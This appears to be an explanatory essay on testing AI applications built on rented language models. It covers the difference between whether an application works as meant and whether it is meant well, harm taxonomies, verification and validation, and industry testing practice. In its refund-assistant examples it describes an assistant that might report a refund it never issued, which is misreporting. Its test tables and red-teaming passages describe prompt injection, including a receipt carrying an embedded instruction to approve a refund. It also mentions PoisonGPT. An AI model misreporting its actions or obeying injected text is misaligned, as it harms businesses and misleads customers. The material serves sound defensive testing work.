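# Checking that an AI application does what its builders intend, and whether they intend well

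## Two questions about an application: does it work as meant, and is it meant well?

An AI application is software that uses a trained model for part of its work, such as a shop's help-desk chatbot or a program that turns a doctor's dictation into a medical record. In most new applications the model is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to take in text and produce text. Few of the companies that sell or use these applications train the model themselves. Most applications are built on a model rented from a model provider, the organisation that trained it. The builder is whoever makes the application, and the deployer is whoever puts it into use. If a hospital buys a dictation program from a start-up, the start-up is the builder and the hospital is the deployer. Many of the models for rent are closed, meaning that the builder can send them text and get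 text back but cannot inspect the training data or the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's outputs.

The builder is responsible for a product whose main part it cannot inspect, and everyone else who depends on the product knows even less. There are two questions to ask about it. The first, conformity, is whether the application does what its builder intends. The second, purpose, is what the builder or deployer wants the application to achieve, and whether that is harmless. People often confuse the two, mostly because a bad outcome can look the same from outside whichever one is at fault.

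### The parts of an application and who controls them

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use a customer-service chatbot to show how many hands such a product passes through. One organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, a developer adds safeguards and company knowledge, and the customers shape it further by using it. The usual parts are these:

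| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text | Model provider |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the model by further training on chosen examples | Builder picks the examples; for a closed model the provider runs the training |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before any user writes | Builder, within the provider's own rules |
| Retrieved documents | Supply passages that a search has found, such as a current price list, for the model to answer from | Builder or deployer picks the collection; other people may write the documents |
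| Tools | Let the model trigger actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund | Builder connects them; an outside company often runs the service behind them |
| Filters | Block unwanted inputs or outputs | Provider and builder can each add their own |
| History and settings | Carry over earlier messages and personal preferences | User, within what the builder allows |

Neumann and Singh observe that each party generally sees only the parts it manages. The provider knows how it trained the model but can't see the builder's database. The builder knows the database but may learn of a change to the model only when the answers begin to differ. The user sees only the reply. Using an open model, whose weights anyone can download, solves only part of this problem, because the software around the model can stay hidden. The problem is worse when the model picks its own tools while running,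 because the application then puts together a new chain of parts for each task.

Neumann and Singh give an invented example of what can go wrong. An employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. The application fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, sends them to an outside service that classifies the situation as a crisis, and passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. Ordinary stress ends up as a formal report in a workplace file. This can happen without any single part malfunctioning. They argue for a new kind of audit and do not measure how often this happens, but their example shows why testing each part alone can miss a fault in the whole.

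### Four combinations

Whether an application works as meant is a separate question from whether it is meant well. A help-desk chatbot that correctly quotes the shop's refund rules works as meant and is meant well. Many other applications are meant well but fail. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites research on medical speech-to-text tools that put racial commentary, violent rhetoric and imaginary treatments into patients' records, which nobody at the hospital or the software company can have wanted.

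A chatbot might pose as a bank's help desk to get customers to reveal their passwords. If it does this reliably, it works as its builder intended, but it is meant to harm. Its builder would be right to call it well tested. Until it asks for a password, its answers may be as polite and accurate as those of an honest help-desk chatbot.

That leaves applications that are meant to do harm but don't work. FraudGPT and WormGPT were chatbots advertised to criminals as help with cyberattacks, and they reportedly lacked the abilities their sellers claimed. François and colleagues describe them in a footnote as closer to scams, but cite only a single post on X, so the case is better as an illustration than as an established finding. If the reports are right, the product failed buyers who wanted to break into computers but worked for sellers who wanted the buyers' money. Whether an application works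 as meant therefore depends on whose intention is being considered, and an investigator has to specify that first.

### Weapons, hammers and inappropriate deployments

The paper by François and colleagues came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. It includes a scheme that sorts harms by the intentions of the builder and the user.

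A system that its builder designed and tuned for harmful capabilities is like a weapon, likely to do harm in any setting. A general-purpose system is more like a hammer, which a user can deliberately turn into a weapon or hurt someone with through carelessness. François and colleagues regard users' intentions as harder to judge than builders', and note that they may change over time. They therefore also consider the user's ability, since a person with bad intentions is more dangerous if they have the skill to carry them out.

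In this scheme, intentional harm covers bad intent by either the builder or the user. The paper's builder example is PoisonGPT, a model altered to spread misinformation, and its user example is someone who uses an AI system for bioterrorism. PoisonGPT is an awkward choice because its maker, the company Mithril Security, explained on its own blog how it had hidden the altered model on a public model-sharing site. This suggests that the purpose was to warn, though anyone judging by the model's outputs alone would have concluded that it was meant to do harm.

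Unintentional harm covers systems built without harmful intent that still cause bad outcomes, including cases where users misuse a system unknowingly or use it outside its intended scope. François and colleagues single out "inappropriate deployments", in which a system is released before it is mature, or its shortcomings hurt people because somebody misunderstood or miscommunicated how the model behaves. These cases involve no abuse, but often somebody has neglected to work out what the system can and cannot do. François and colleagues place that responsibility on both the builder and the user.

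*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts an older case that fits the description well, in which the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams in Britain on behalf of others. ETS classed 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. Nobody should have relied on these results unchecked, but the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, lacked the expertise to check them and began cancelling visas before taking any expert opinion on the voice evidence. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1 to 30 per cent. Some people had cheated, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone set out to punish honest students.

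The case also shows a weakness in the scheme, which has only two roles. The "user" who shares the blame here is a government department, and the people who suffered never used the software. In an application built on a rented model, the builder, the deployer, the model provider and the person affected are often four different parties, but the scheme has no separate place for the last three. Judging a builder's intention from the design is also harder than the weapon comparison suggests, because a customer usually sees neither the system prompt nor the fine-tuning.

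### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described the division between intended and unintended harm as already the prevailing approach. They use "misuse" for cases where people use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and "accidents" for harms that arise because a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They wrote the essay to add a third category, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that push even competent and well-meaning people towards risky choices. New technology can itself change those incentives and surroundings.

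Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. For an accident, it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. A risk is structural when changing any one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

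Their main case is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators then found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the collision, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Raji and colleagues, unlike Zwetsloot and Dafoe, list a failure to detect the pedestrian, but they too give more weight to the missing safeguards and the company's safety culture. The engineers meant no harm, but with respect to the brake, the car did what they had set it up to do.

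A related distinction is between safety and security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack. Usage varies, and they point out that the *International AI Safety Report* puts malicious use under safety as well. They keep the terms apart because a check that works against accidental errors can be worthless against someone who knows about it, which they illustrate with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message by a public rule. Bob receives some message *m′* and accepts it if CRC(*m′*) equals *S*. This catches most errors caused by noise on the line, but it does not stop Eve from replacing the message with her own and attaching a newly computed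 checksum. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

In AI systems, safety and security overlap. An attacker can use prompt injection, placing text in an application's input so that the model departs from the builder's instructions, and the application may then give harmful advice to an innocent user. Careless handling of inputs, which is a safety flaw, makes the attack easier. However, neither definition covers a malicious builder well. Security in Lin and colleagues' sense protects the system and its data against an adversary, so a fraudster's chatbot may be very secure even though its users are the ones who need protection.

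### Mixed, unknown and negligent intentions

All these divisions assume that somebody can say what was intended, and often nobody can, even in a written description of a risk. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and coded by cause the 1,480 that gave enough detail. The frameworks presented 35 per cent of these as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. The other 30 per cent had no clear intention or could arise either way, and 67 of the 74 documents contained at least one risk of that kind. These percentages measure how people write about risk. Measuring how often anyone does harm on purpose would require incident counts.

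Slattery and colleagues also use "intentional" differently from ordinary speech. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Suppose a company foresees that its application will hurt some users, regrets this, and releases the application anyway. By their definition the harm is intentional because the company expected it, but few people would call it misuse.

Krueger (2023) is bothered by this middle ground in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about AI catastrophes. He complains that the word "accident" makes an obvious risk that developers did not take seriously sound like something nobody could have predicted. In the comments, he adds that a known side effect is not an accident. Seb Farquhar replied that he took Krueger to mean that negligent but unintended harm falls between accident and misuse. Steven Byrnes disputed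 the premise, writing that people get blamed for accidents all the time and that the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

Byrnes seems right that a harm can be an "accident" and still be someone's fault. But Krueger has a point about using only two categories, since people can then easily classify negligence as bad luck. The simplest fix is to define "accident" as harm that nobody involved intended, however careless they were, and to ask about carelessness separately.

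Intentions can also be spread over several people. In the Uber case, the engineers wanted a smoother ride and the executives wanted a unit worth keeping. An application built on another company's model involves more parties, who may not know what the others want. The provider can intend a helpful general assistant, while the builder wants an engaging companion and the deployer wants longer sessions and more subscriptions. If the product keeps lonely people talking all night, whether that was intended depends on which of them is asked.

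Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI tend to assume the systems work, and so overlook the possibility that a harmful product is simply broken. They started from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. One of their examples of an engineering failure is a formula Idaho used to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. The state's team had to throw out two-thirds of its records because of errors and nonsensical data, and built the formula from the rest.

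Since Raji and colleagues selected their 283 cases for failure, we cannot use them to estimate what share of harmful systems are broken. The cases do show that a product can do serious damage without malice or much capability. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could reasonably say that fears about the misuse of language models exceeded what the models could do, but models have become far more capable since. The paper's failure groups hold up better, and the one on communication also concerns intention, because a product can both fail to work and be dishonestly meant. ScaleFactor, a start-up, sold what it called AI accounting to small businesses, but according to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors.

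### Choosing the remedy

Even when cases are mixed, it is worth asking about purpose as well as outcomes, because the remedy depends on the answer. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent and competence as separate dimensions of a risk and lists measures for each, with no overlap between those for intentional and unintentional harm. The measures against intentional harm include checking customers' identities, detecting and disrupting malicious use, and tightening security around models. Those against unintentional harm are accountability mechanisms and analysis of what caused past incidents. Chin does not test whether any of these measures work, and has much larger dangers in mind than a faulty chatbot.

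The sensible response to the dictation program that invents treatments is to find the faulty part, fix it and test again, with a person checking the records in the meantime. The same steps would make the fake bank help desk better at deceiving people, so the useful response there is to cut off its access to the model, warn the victims and pursue the people behind it. The Uber crash needs a different response from either, because more careful engineers under the same pressure might well have switched off the same brake.

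Judging an application only by its outcomes is most clearly a mistake when a criminal product fails. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the discussion under Krueger's post, proposed that if someone tries to become a dictator with the help of AI and loses control of it, the disaster should be classed as an accident, because what the person wanted no longer matters. That may be right for predicting how the disaster unfolds, but it is poor guidance for deciding how to treat the builder of a useless hacking tool. Nobody should repair the tool for its builder, and a provider that leaves the account open risks the next version working.

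### Verification and validation

Even when the builder means well, finding out whether an application works as meant takes two separate checks, which engineers call verification and validation. Verification checks whether the product meets its written specification, and validation checks whether that specification describes what people wanted. Suppose a help-desk chatbot's specification says that it must answer refund questions only from the policy document. A tester can ask it five hundred questions and find that every answer matches the document. If the document is two years out of date and lists an old refund deadline, the chatbot passes verification but fails validation, because it gives customers the wrong deadline.

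Raji and colleagues find the same gap when they try to define a working product. Meeting the vendor's claims is not enough, they note, because the vendor may have chosen a specification too weak for the problem. Fitness for the intended use is also an incomplete test, because some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. And if "working" means meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the product, the term covers nearly every ethical complaint about AI.

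A branch of the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face-matching service Rekognition by running photographs of members of Congress against a database of police mugshots. At the default setting, the service falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent, as Raji and colleagues report, and the advice to raise them was in manuals that users did not read. Software that performs exactly as specified at an 80 per cent threshold can pass verification and still be unfit for picking out suspects.

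A builder can do much of the verification alone if the specification is precise enough to test. Validation needs the people who will use the application or be affected by its results, because they know things the specification left out. Neither check shows whether the application's purpose is good. A fraudster can specify that a chatbot must obtain a password within ten messages, measure that it does, and confirm with his accomplices that they wanted passwords.

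## How builders turn an intention into tests

To verify an application, its builder needs a list of requests with a correct result for each. Writing that list from a plain statement of what the business wants is harder than it sounds, even for a very simple product.

### A refund assistant

Suppose a shop wants an assistant on its website to handle refunds. The manager tells the builder that the assistant should refund within 30 days with a receipt and pass anything over 100 pounds to a person. The assistant runs on a rented model and has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and hand the conversation to a member of staff.

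Anyone writing tests for the rule will find questions it leaves open. Do the 30 days run from purchase or delivery, and does day 30 count? Is a coat that cost exactly £100 "over 100 pounds"? If a customer returns two £75 jackets from one order, does the limit apply to each jacket or to the total? If a customer returns a £150 coat on day 40, should the assistant refuse because the return is late, or leave the decision to someone else because of the price? The builder should ask the shop, because tests based on the builder's guesses may not check what the shop intended.

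Suppose the manager decides that the days run from the purchase date on the receipt and that day 30 counts. Exactly £100 is within the limit, which applies to everything a customer returns from one order. Anything above the limit goes to a person, even if it is late. The builder can now write tests like these:

| Kind of test | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £40 kettle, day 10, receipt attached | Refund of £40 |
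| Ordinary | £40 kettle, day 10, no receipt | No refund; the reply explains that the shop needs a receipt |
| Boundary | £40 kettle with receipt, on day 30 and again on day 31 | Refund on day 30, none on day 31 |
| Boundary | Coat with receipt on day 10, at £100.00 and again at £100.01 | Refund for the first, handover to staff for the second |
| Two rules at once | £150 coat, day 40, receipt attached | Handover to staff |
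| Out of scope | Customer wants help with a parking fine | Polite refusal; no tool used |
| Out of scope, but close | Customer wants a refund on a kettle from another shop | Polite refusal; no refund |
| Reworded duplicate | The first request again, in slang and with spelling mistakes | Refund of £40, as before |
| Hostile | £40 kettle, day 45; the customer claims that the manager has lifted the time limit | No refund |
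| Hostile | £40 kettle, day 45; the uploaded receipt contains a line telling the assistant to approve the refund | No refund |
| Hostile | Two £75 jackets from one order, in two separate requests | Refund for the first jacket, handover to staff for the second |

The boundary tests come in pairs because an assistant that refunds everything would pass the day-30 test and fail only the day-31 test. Out-of-scope requests that resemble the assistant's real work are usually more informative than the one about the parking fine. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests testing a flight-booking application with requests to book a hotel or cancel somebody else's ticket.

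In the jacket test, unlike the other hostile requests, the customer doesn't need to lie or plant instructions. An honest customer who changes their mind about one jacket on Monday and the other on Thursday would send the same messages. The builder can't tell the motive from the messages and doesn't need to, because the right result is the same either way.

Each expected result covers both what the assistant does and what it tells the customer, and the two can differ. The assistant might announce a refund without using the refund tool, or apologise that it cannot help and pay out anyway. A test that checks only the reply would miss both faults.

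### Deciding whether an answer is right

A test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For most software the oracle is trivial, because the tester writes down the expected value and the computer compares it with the actual one. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this comparison fails for applications built on language models. The same question can have many correct answers in different words, and the right answer can also depend on earlier messages and on documents the application has fetched. This is called the oracle problem, and builders have several partial solutions to it.

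The easiest tests check actions instead of words. After each test of the refund assistant, a short program can read the log of tool calls and confirm that the assistant issued a refund of exactly £40, or none. Code can also check formats, such as whether a handover note contains an order number. These checks cost little to run, give the same result every time, and cover most of the table above.

Ma and colleagues divide an application into an outer shell of ordinary code, a middle layer that assembles the model's instructions and context, and the model itself. Established testing methods work well in the shell but less well closer to the model, so builders have good reason to put as much of the rule as possible in the shell. If the refund tool itself compares the dates and rejects day 31, anyone can test the time limit with simple arithmetic, and no customer can persuade the assistant to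 waive it. Builders still need another kind of check for what the assistant tells people about the rule.

The builder can write reference answers and measure how closely the replies match them. Counting shared words is simple but penalises good paraphrases; IMDA gives the example of a cat asleep on a "sofa" and a feline snoozing on a "couch". It can also give wrong answers high scores. "You can get a refund within 30 days" and "You can get a refund within 90 days" share seven of their eight words, but the second could cost the shop a lot of money. Other programs score similarity of meaning, but somebody has to choose the score that counts as a match, which Ma and colleagues describe as a key difficulty.

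IMDA recommends breaking long answers into separate claims and computing two figures:

- precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer
- completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer on refunds makes three claims: the limit is 30 days, the customer needs a receipt, and staff decide refunds over £100. The assistant's reply gives the first two correctly, then adds two false claims, that return postage is free and that the money will arrive tomorrow. Two of its four claims are correct, so its precision is 50 per cent. It includes two of the three reference claims, so its completeness is 67 per cent. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application might put precision first, since a user who gets an incomplete answer can ask again. That is reasonable in general, but a customer who isn't told about the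 receipt may throw it away before thinking to ask.

Without a reference answer, the builder can check whether the shop's policy document supports every claim in a reply. Testers call this grounding. The check catches invented claims but not errors in the policy document.

Another kind of test doesn't need a known correct answer. The tester changes one detail of a request and compares the two outputs. The decision should stay the same if only the customer's name changes, but it should change if the purchase date moves from day 10 to day 40. IMDA lists such tests as a check for bias. It also describes a related tool, KnowOrNot, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), which removes one piece of information at a time from what the model is given and checks whether the model still tries to answer. Builders also need tests with known correct answers, because consistent decisions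 can still be wrong. For example, an assistant that refuses everybody treats all names alike.

Somebody has to read the replies to judge tone, clarity and anything else that is hard to reduce to a rule. Experts do this well, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Builders with thousands of replies to grade therefore often use a judge model, a second language model that receives the request, the reply and the grading criteria and returns a verdict. A judge model works better with a narrow question, such as "Does this reply promise anything that the policy does not offer?", than with a vague one like "Is this a good reply?", which leaves the model to choose the standard.

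IMDA warns that judge models can give different verdicts on different runs, favour longer answers and share the weaknesses they are meant to detect. Training a judge for one narrow task makes it more consistent, but this requires suitable examples, and the judge may not work as well on other tasks. Whether or not a judge has been trained this way, IMDA wants human experts to check a sample of its verdicts. The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, combined several of these methods. They measured shared wording, checked each sentence's meaning against the judgment, and then had people read the summaries for errors the automatic scores had missed.

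### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA published the first full version of its kit in January 2026, after more than 60 companies gave feedback in a public consultation. The guidelines are for applications that produce text, and they focus on testing just before release, when all the parts are in place. Under the guidelines, builders first identify the relevant risks and set thresholds for them, then run the tests, and finally assess the results.

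The first step mainly saves effort. The builder lists the application's common uses and asks which of five risks apply to each, and how much harm a failure would do. An application that acts without human review, or produces more output than anyone can read, needs more testing. IMDA also asks builders to consider people who don't use the application but are affected by it, such as patients whose doctor relies on a diagnosis program.

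The five risks mix accident and attack, which the kit does not separate. Applied to the refund assistant, they look roughly like this:

| Risk in the kit | Possible failure of the refund assistant | Mainly accident or attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | It quotes a 60-day limit | Accident |
| Bias in decision making | It refuses one customer and pays another with the same kind of receipt | Accident |
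| Undesirable content | It insults an angry customer | Either |
| Data leakage | It reveals another customer's order | Either |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | It pays out because a forged message claims the manager's approval | Attack |

Testing for accidental data leaks differs from testing for theft. To find an accidental leak, the tester asks ordinary questions about orders and checks whose details appear in the replies. To find out whether a thief could extract the same details, the tester has to pretend, insist, rephrase and build up to the request over several messages. A fixed list of prompts is poor at this because an attacker's next message depends on the last reply. IMDA therefore pairs fixed lists with red teaming, in which people or programs probe the application and adapt as they go. Its definition of red teaming also includes harmless but confusing requests.

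IMDA puts output testing first, which judges the whole application by its responses alone. Component testing comes next and checks individual parts, such as the document search or the input filter. A tester can try a part by itself or switch it off and see how the application's results change. This helps locate faults that output testing has found, but IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look fine, because an application can answer correctly while one of its parts is broken. Suppose the refund assistant's search fetches the delivery policy instead of the refund policy, and the model supplies a common figure, 30 days, that happens to match the shop's limit. If the shop shortens the limit to 14 days, the assistant may still say 30.

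For applications that answer from retrieved documents, the kit compares the process to an open-book exam. A student who gets a question wrong either opened the book at the wrong chapter or misread the right one. The tester can tell which kind of error occurred by recording the passages the search retrieved for each question. If the relevant passage is missing, the search needs work. If it is there and the answer is still wrong, the builder should look at the model's instructions, or at whether irrelevant passages are crowding out the useful one. IMDA suggests focusing first on whether the search finds everything relevant, because models can usually answer well despite some irrelevant material.

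### Thresholds and the testing pilot

IMDA sets no universal pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own, preferably before testing, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Some failures should have a threshold of zero, such as producing terrorist content or child abuse material in response to known prompts. For other failures, a builder can compare the application with the people who previously did the job, competing products, the underlying model or an earlier version of the application. IMDA allows thresholds to change after testing with good justification, such as a later safeguard that will catch the error. This is sensible, but a builder with a launch date to meet could also use it to justify a weaker standard.

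Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government chatbots, offers 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95 per cent of responses to be safe. A chatbot tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass, so the overall score cannot be the only test. For the most serious cases, such as harmful specialist advice, a single failure calls for investigation whatever the score. Similarly, a shop using the refund assistant might accept an awkward tone in one reply out of twenty, but should want no unauthorised refunds in its tests.

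The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are enough to reveal common faults but far too few to reveal rare ones. A footnote that refers to the pilot's main report gives roughly 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, but the standard calculation for independent tests gives about 92,000.

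In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, run by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, more than 30 companies from a range of sectors tested real applications. One was AskMax, the chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport. The testing company Prism Eval attacked it with an automated tool that wrote hostile prompts in six categories, scored the replies with a judge model and revised the prompts in response. IMDA says this method reached unusual cases that a person would struggle to think of, and that future tests would benefit from more attack techniques specific to the chatbot's setting.

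The testing company Resaro examined FinMate, which summarises alerts about possible money laundering for bank investigators. Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic defects such as missing values or contradictory figures. It extracted the facts from each summary and compared them with the underlying data, using precision to detect invented facts. Precision suits that purpose, but by itself it does not penalise a summary for leaving out a suspicious payment.

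The kit includes no scores for either application, so we can learn about method from the two cases but little about how reliable such products are. The companies were presumably also more willing than most to let outsiders examine their work.

IMDA assumes throughout that the builder means well. It defines testing as checking that applications perform safely and reliably, "in alignment with the intended purpose of the organisation or developer". The fraudster behind the fake bank help desk could follow much of this guidance, for instance by testing that a suspicious victim cannot throw the chatbot off course. He would also set the thresholds and choose which forbidden content to test for. An independent tester might well notice the product's purpose, but the guidelines are voluntary and the fraudster would be unlikely to hire one. Assuming good intentions is reasonable in a guide for honest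 builders, but a completed test report is weak evidence of good faith unless someone else chose the tests.

### Testing again after a change

The builder of the refund assistant has to keep testing it after release. IMDA tells builders to keep monitoring and to repeat the relevant tests after making improvements. For example, adding a sentence to the system prompt that asks the assistant to be understanding with upset customers might improve its tone but also lead it to pay out on day 31. A change of model by the provider can have similar side effects.

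A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. A language model's wording will differ between runs even without a change, so Ma and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour. In their example, a code-writing application receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function, and at least 95 per cent of the resulting programs should work, whatever their style. For the refund assistant, the builder would check that the same customers get their money back before and after the change, even if the apologies are worded differently.

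A release gate turns the results into a decision about whether the new version may go out. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed one such gate for four weeks at an internal marketing assistant that had not yet reached outside customers. The assistant consisted of eight specialised agents, programs that each handle part of a request. Every time developers merged new code, a script put a bank of questions to the assistant and computed five measures:

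- It had to complete at least 80 per cent of its tasks without a detected fault.
- It had to keep the thread of the conversation in at least 90 per cent of multi-turn research tests.
- Ninety-five per cent of responses had to arrive within 15 seconds.
- It had to pass at least 95 per cent of the safety tests.
- It had to give a source in at least 80 per cent of the answers that required one.

A version that met all five thresholds went forward. The gate rejected a version if any measure fell below a critical line, for example 70 per cent of its threshold, and an engineer reviewed anything in between. Under this rule, a version that failed 30 per cent of its safety tests would have gone to an engineer instead of being rejected, because it passed 70 per cent and the critical line for safety was 66.5 per cent. A refund assistant would need a much stricter line for unauthorised payments.

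Over 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 versions and rejected two. Both rejected versions gave sources in only 50 per cent of the relevant answers, below the critical threshold of 56 per cent. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with individual measures removed. Both versions would have been promoted without the measure for sources, but removing the measure for safety changed no decisions.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. The two rejections were the first two runs of the study, and every later version passed, so the gate never caught a change that made a good version worse, which is the main purpose of a regression test. The recalculation is also nearly circular, because the two versions counted as severe failures due to their lack of sources. Maiorano acknowledges that the measure checked whether a source was present but not whether it supported the answer. A refund assistant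 could therefore pass by citing the policy page even if it quoted the wrong deadline.

The study is better evidence that testing is quick enough to do often. A typical run took just under seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds. Maiorano's team kept adding tests based on failures and newly discovered oddities, and the bank grew from 59 tests to 133 in the main configuration. As it grew, the task completion rate fell slightly but never dropped below 91.5 per cent. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, which is plausible but uncertain because the assistant and the tests were both changing. A builder who wants to compare versions should keep one fixed set of tests alongside the growing one.

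Maiorano also compared the gate with a judge model on 60 sampled cases. Their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge received only the text of each response, so it could not detect that a response had arrived late or come from the wrong agent, but it found poor content that the automatic checks had missed. For the refund assistant, a judge and a log of tool calls would complement each other in the same way.

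### What builders do in practice

Few builders seem to work like this. JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed developers about how they test AI features, and Sokolov, Gasparian and colleagues (2026), in *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features*, report the answers. Respondents could choose more than one:

| How respondents test | Share |
|---|---|
| By hand | 58% |
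| Through user feedback or data from the live product | 42% |
| Through dedicated staff, such as machine-learning engineers | 32% |
| With automated tests that they build using specialised tools | 23% |
| No formal approach | 10% |

When asked about their main difficulties, 56 per cent named testing features whose behaviour varies from run to run. The same team then interviewed eight engineers who build AI applications and found that those without a background in machine learning often did no systematic evaluation before release. These engineers tried the product themselves, shipped it and waited for complaints and usage figures, so in the refund assistant example, a customer would be the first person to test day 31.

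The respondents came from JetBrains' own research panel, and the paper does not give their number. JetBrains also has an interest in the result, because the paper presents its tool for turning a developer's trial runs into repeatable tests. The percentages could still be accurate, but they are better for ranking common habits than for estimating how many builders worldwide have them. The early figures on the tool's uptake don't settle whether it helps, because the first release included the part for inspecting runs but not the part for testing.

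Novices seem to start in much the same way. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 individual reports by students in 21 teams that had built and deployed applications around a language model in a third-year university course. The students most often explored the application by hand with a goal in mind. Improvised testing came second, and fewer students wrote scripted cases or automated tests. Most teams mixed several methods.

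The faults the students found were often in ordinary code. One student described a database error that crashed the program instead of showing the user a message. Other faults came from the model, such as recipes with ingredients missing from the user's photograph, or a wardrobe application that suggested the same outfit whatever the prompt. Some students also faced the oracle problem, though they did not name it. They could not decide whether an output was wrong or just unexpected, so they relied on their own judgement.

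Magalhaes and colleagues caution that students may not represent professionals. The difference could go either way, because the students had less experience, but their course taught them testing techniques and graded them on using them, which is more encouragement than many working engineers get.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of professional practice. It draws on interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people working on products that ranged from clinical record-keeping to voice control in cars. Nearly all built on models they had not trained. Twelve said they started with "vibe checks", informal sessions in which they tried the product and noted how it felt. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts in the field. Thirteen had tried some form of automated testing,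 but only three were using judge models.

One interviewee recalled users thinking aloud while they tried a product. When it did something only loosely related to the request, the engineers saw a bug, but the user was delighted. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a product does what its builders intended, though it may show that they intended the wrong thing. Someone working on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down button doesn't show which of several very specific errors the user has noticed.

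Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, and that researchers should help builders make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. This is plausible for tone. One team didn't realise its chatbot sounded patronising until a young Black woman tried it and told them, and an automatic score would probably have missed that. The argument is weaker for rules about money or dates, because however well builders know the refund assistant, they still need to test it on days 30 and 31.

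The 19 interviews by Van der Maden and colleagues can show that a practice exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. They recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, and acknowledge that this may have favoured people already interested in evaluation and missed teams that had given up on it. They also relied on what people said they did. A larger study they cite, by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that 76.6 per cent of testing effort was manual and that only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms. Those figures are firmer, but they describe one rich company, and a three-person start-up may do better or worse. These samples are also unlikely to include builders with something to hide, who have little reason to volunteer for interviews about their testing.

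Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning their test results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One described a team that measured how well its answers matched the source documents but had no plan for a bad score. When the interviewee asked whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered. Another said that when problems emerged late in development, colleagues preferred to release the product and deal with them later.

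Some of this is a failure of management, but there is a technical cause too. If the refund assistant pays out on day 31, the fault could be in the system prompt, the policy document the search fetched, the order date the lookup returned or the model's handling of dates. A score of 90 per cent does not distinguish between them. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend deciding early how each part might fail and what the team would then adjust, recording what has worked, and changing one thing at a time. Changing one thing at a time is slow, and it can miss faults that need two changes together to fix. But a builder who rewrites the prompt and switches models at the same time will not know which change stopped the day-31 refunds, or which to undo if they come back.

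## What tests of a closed model can prove

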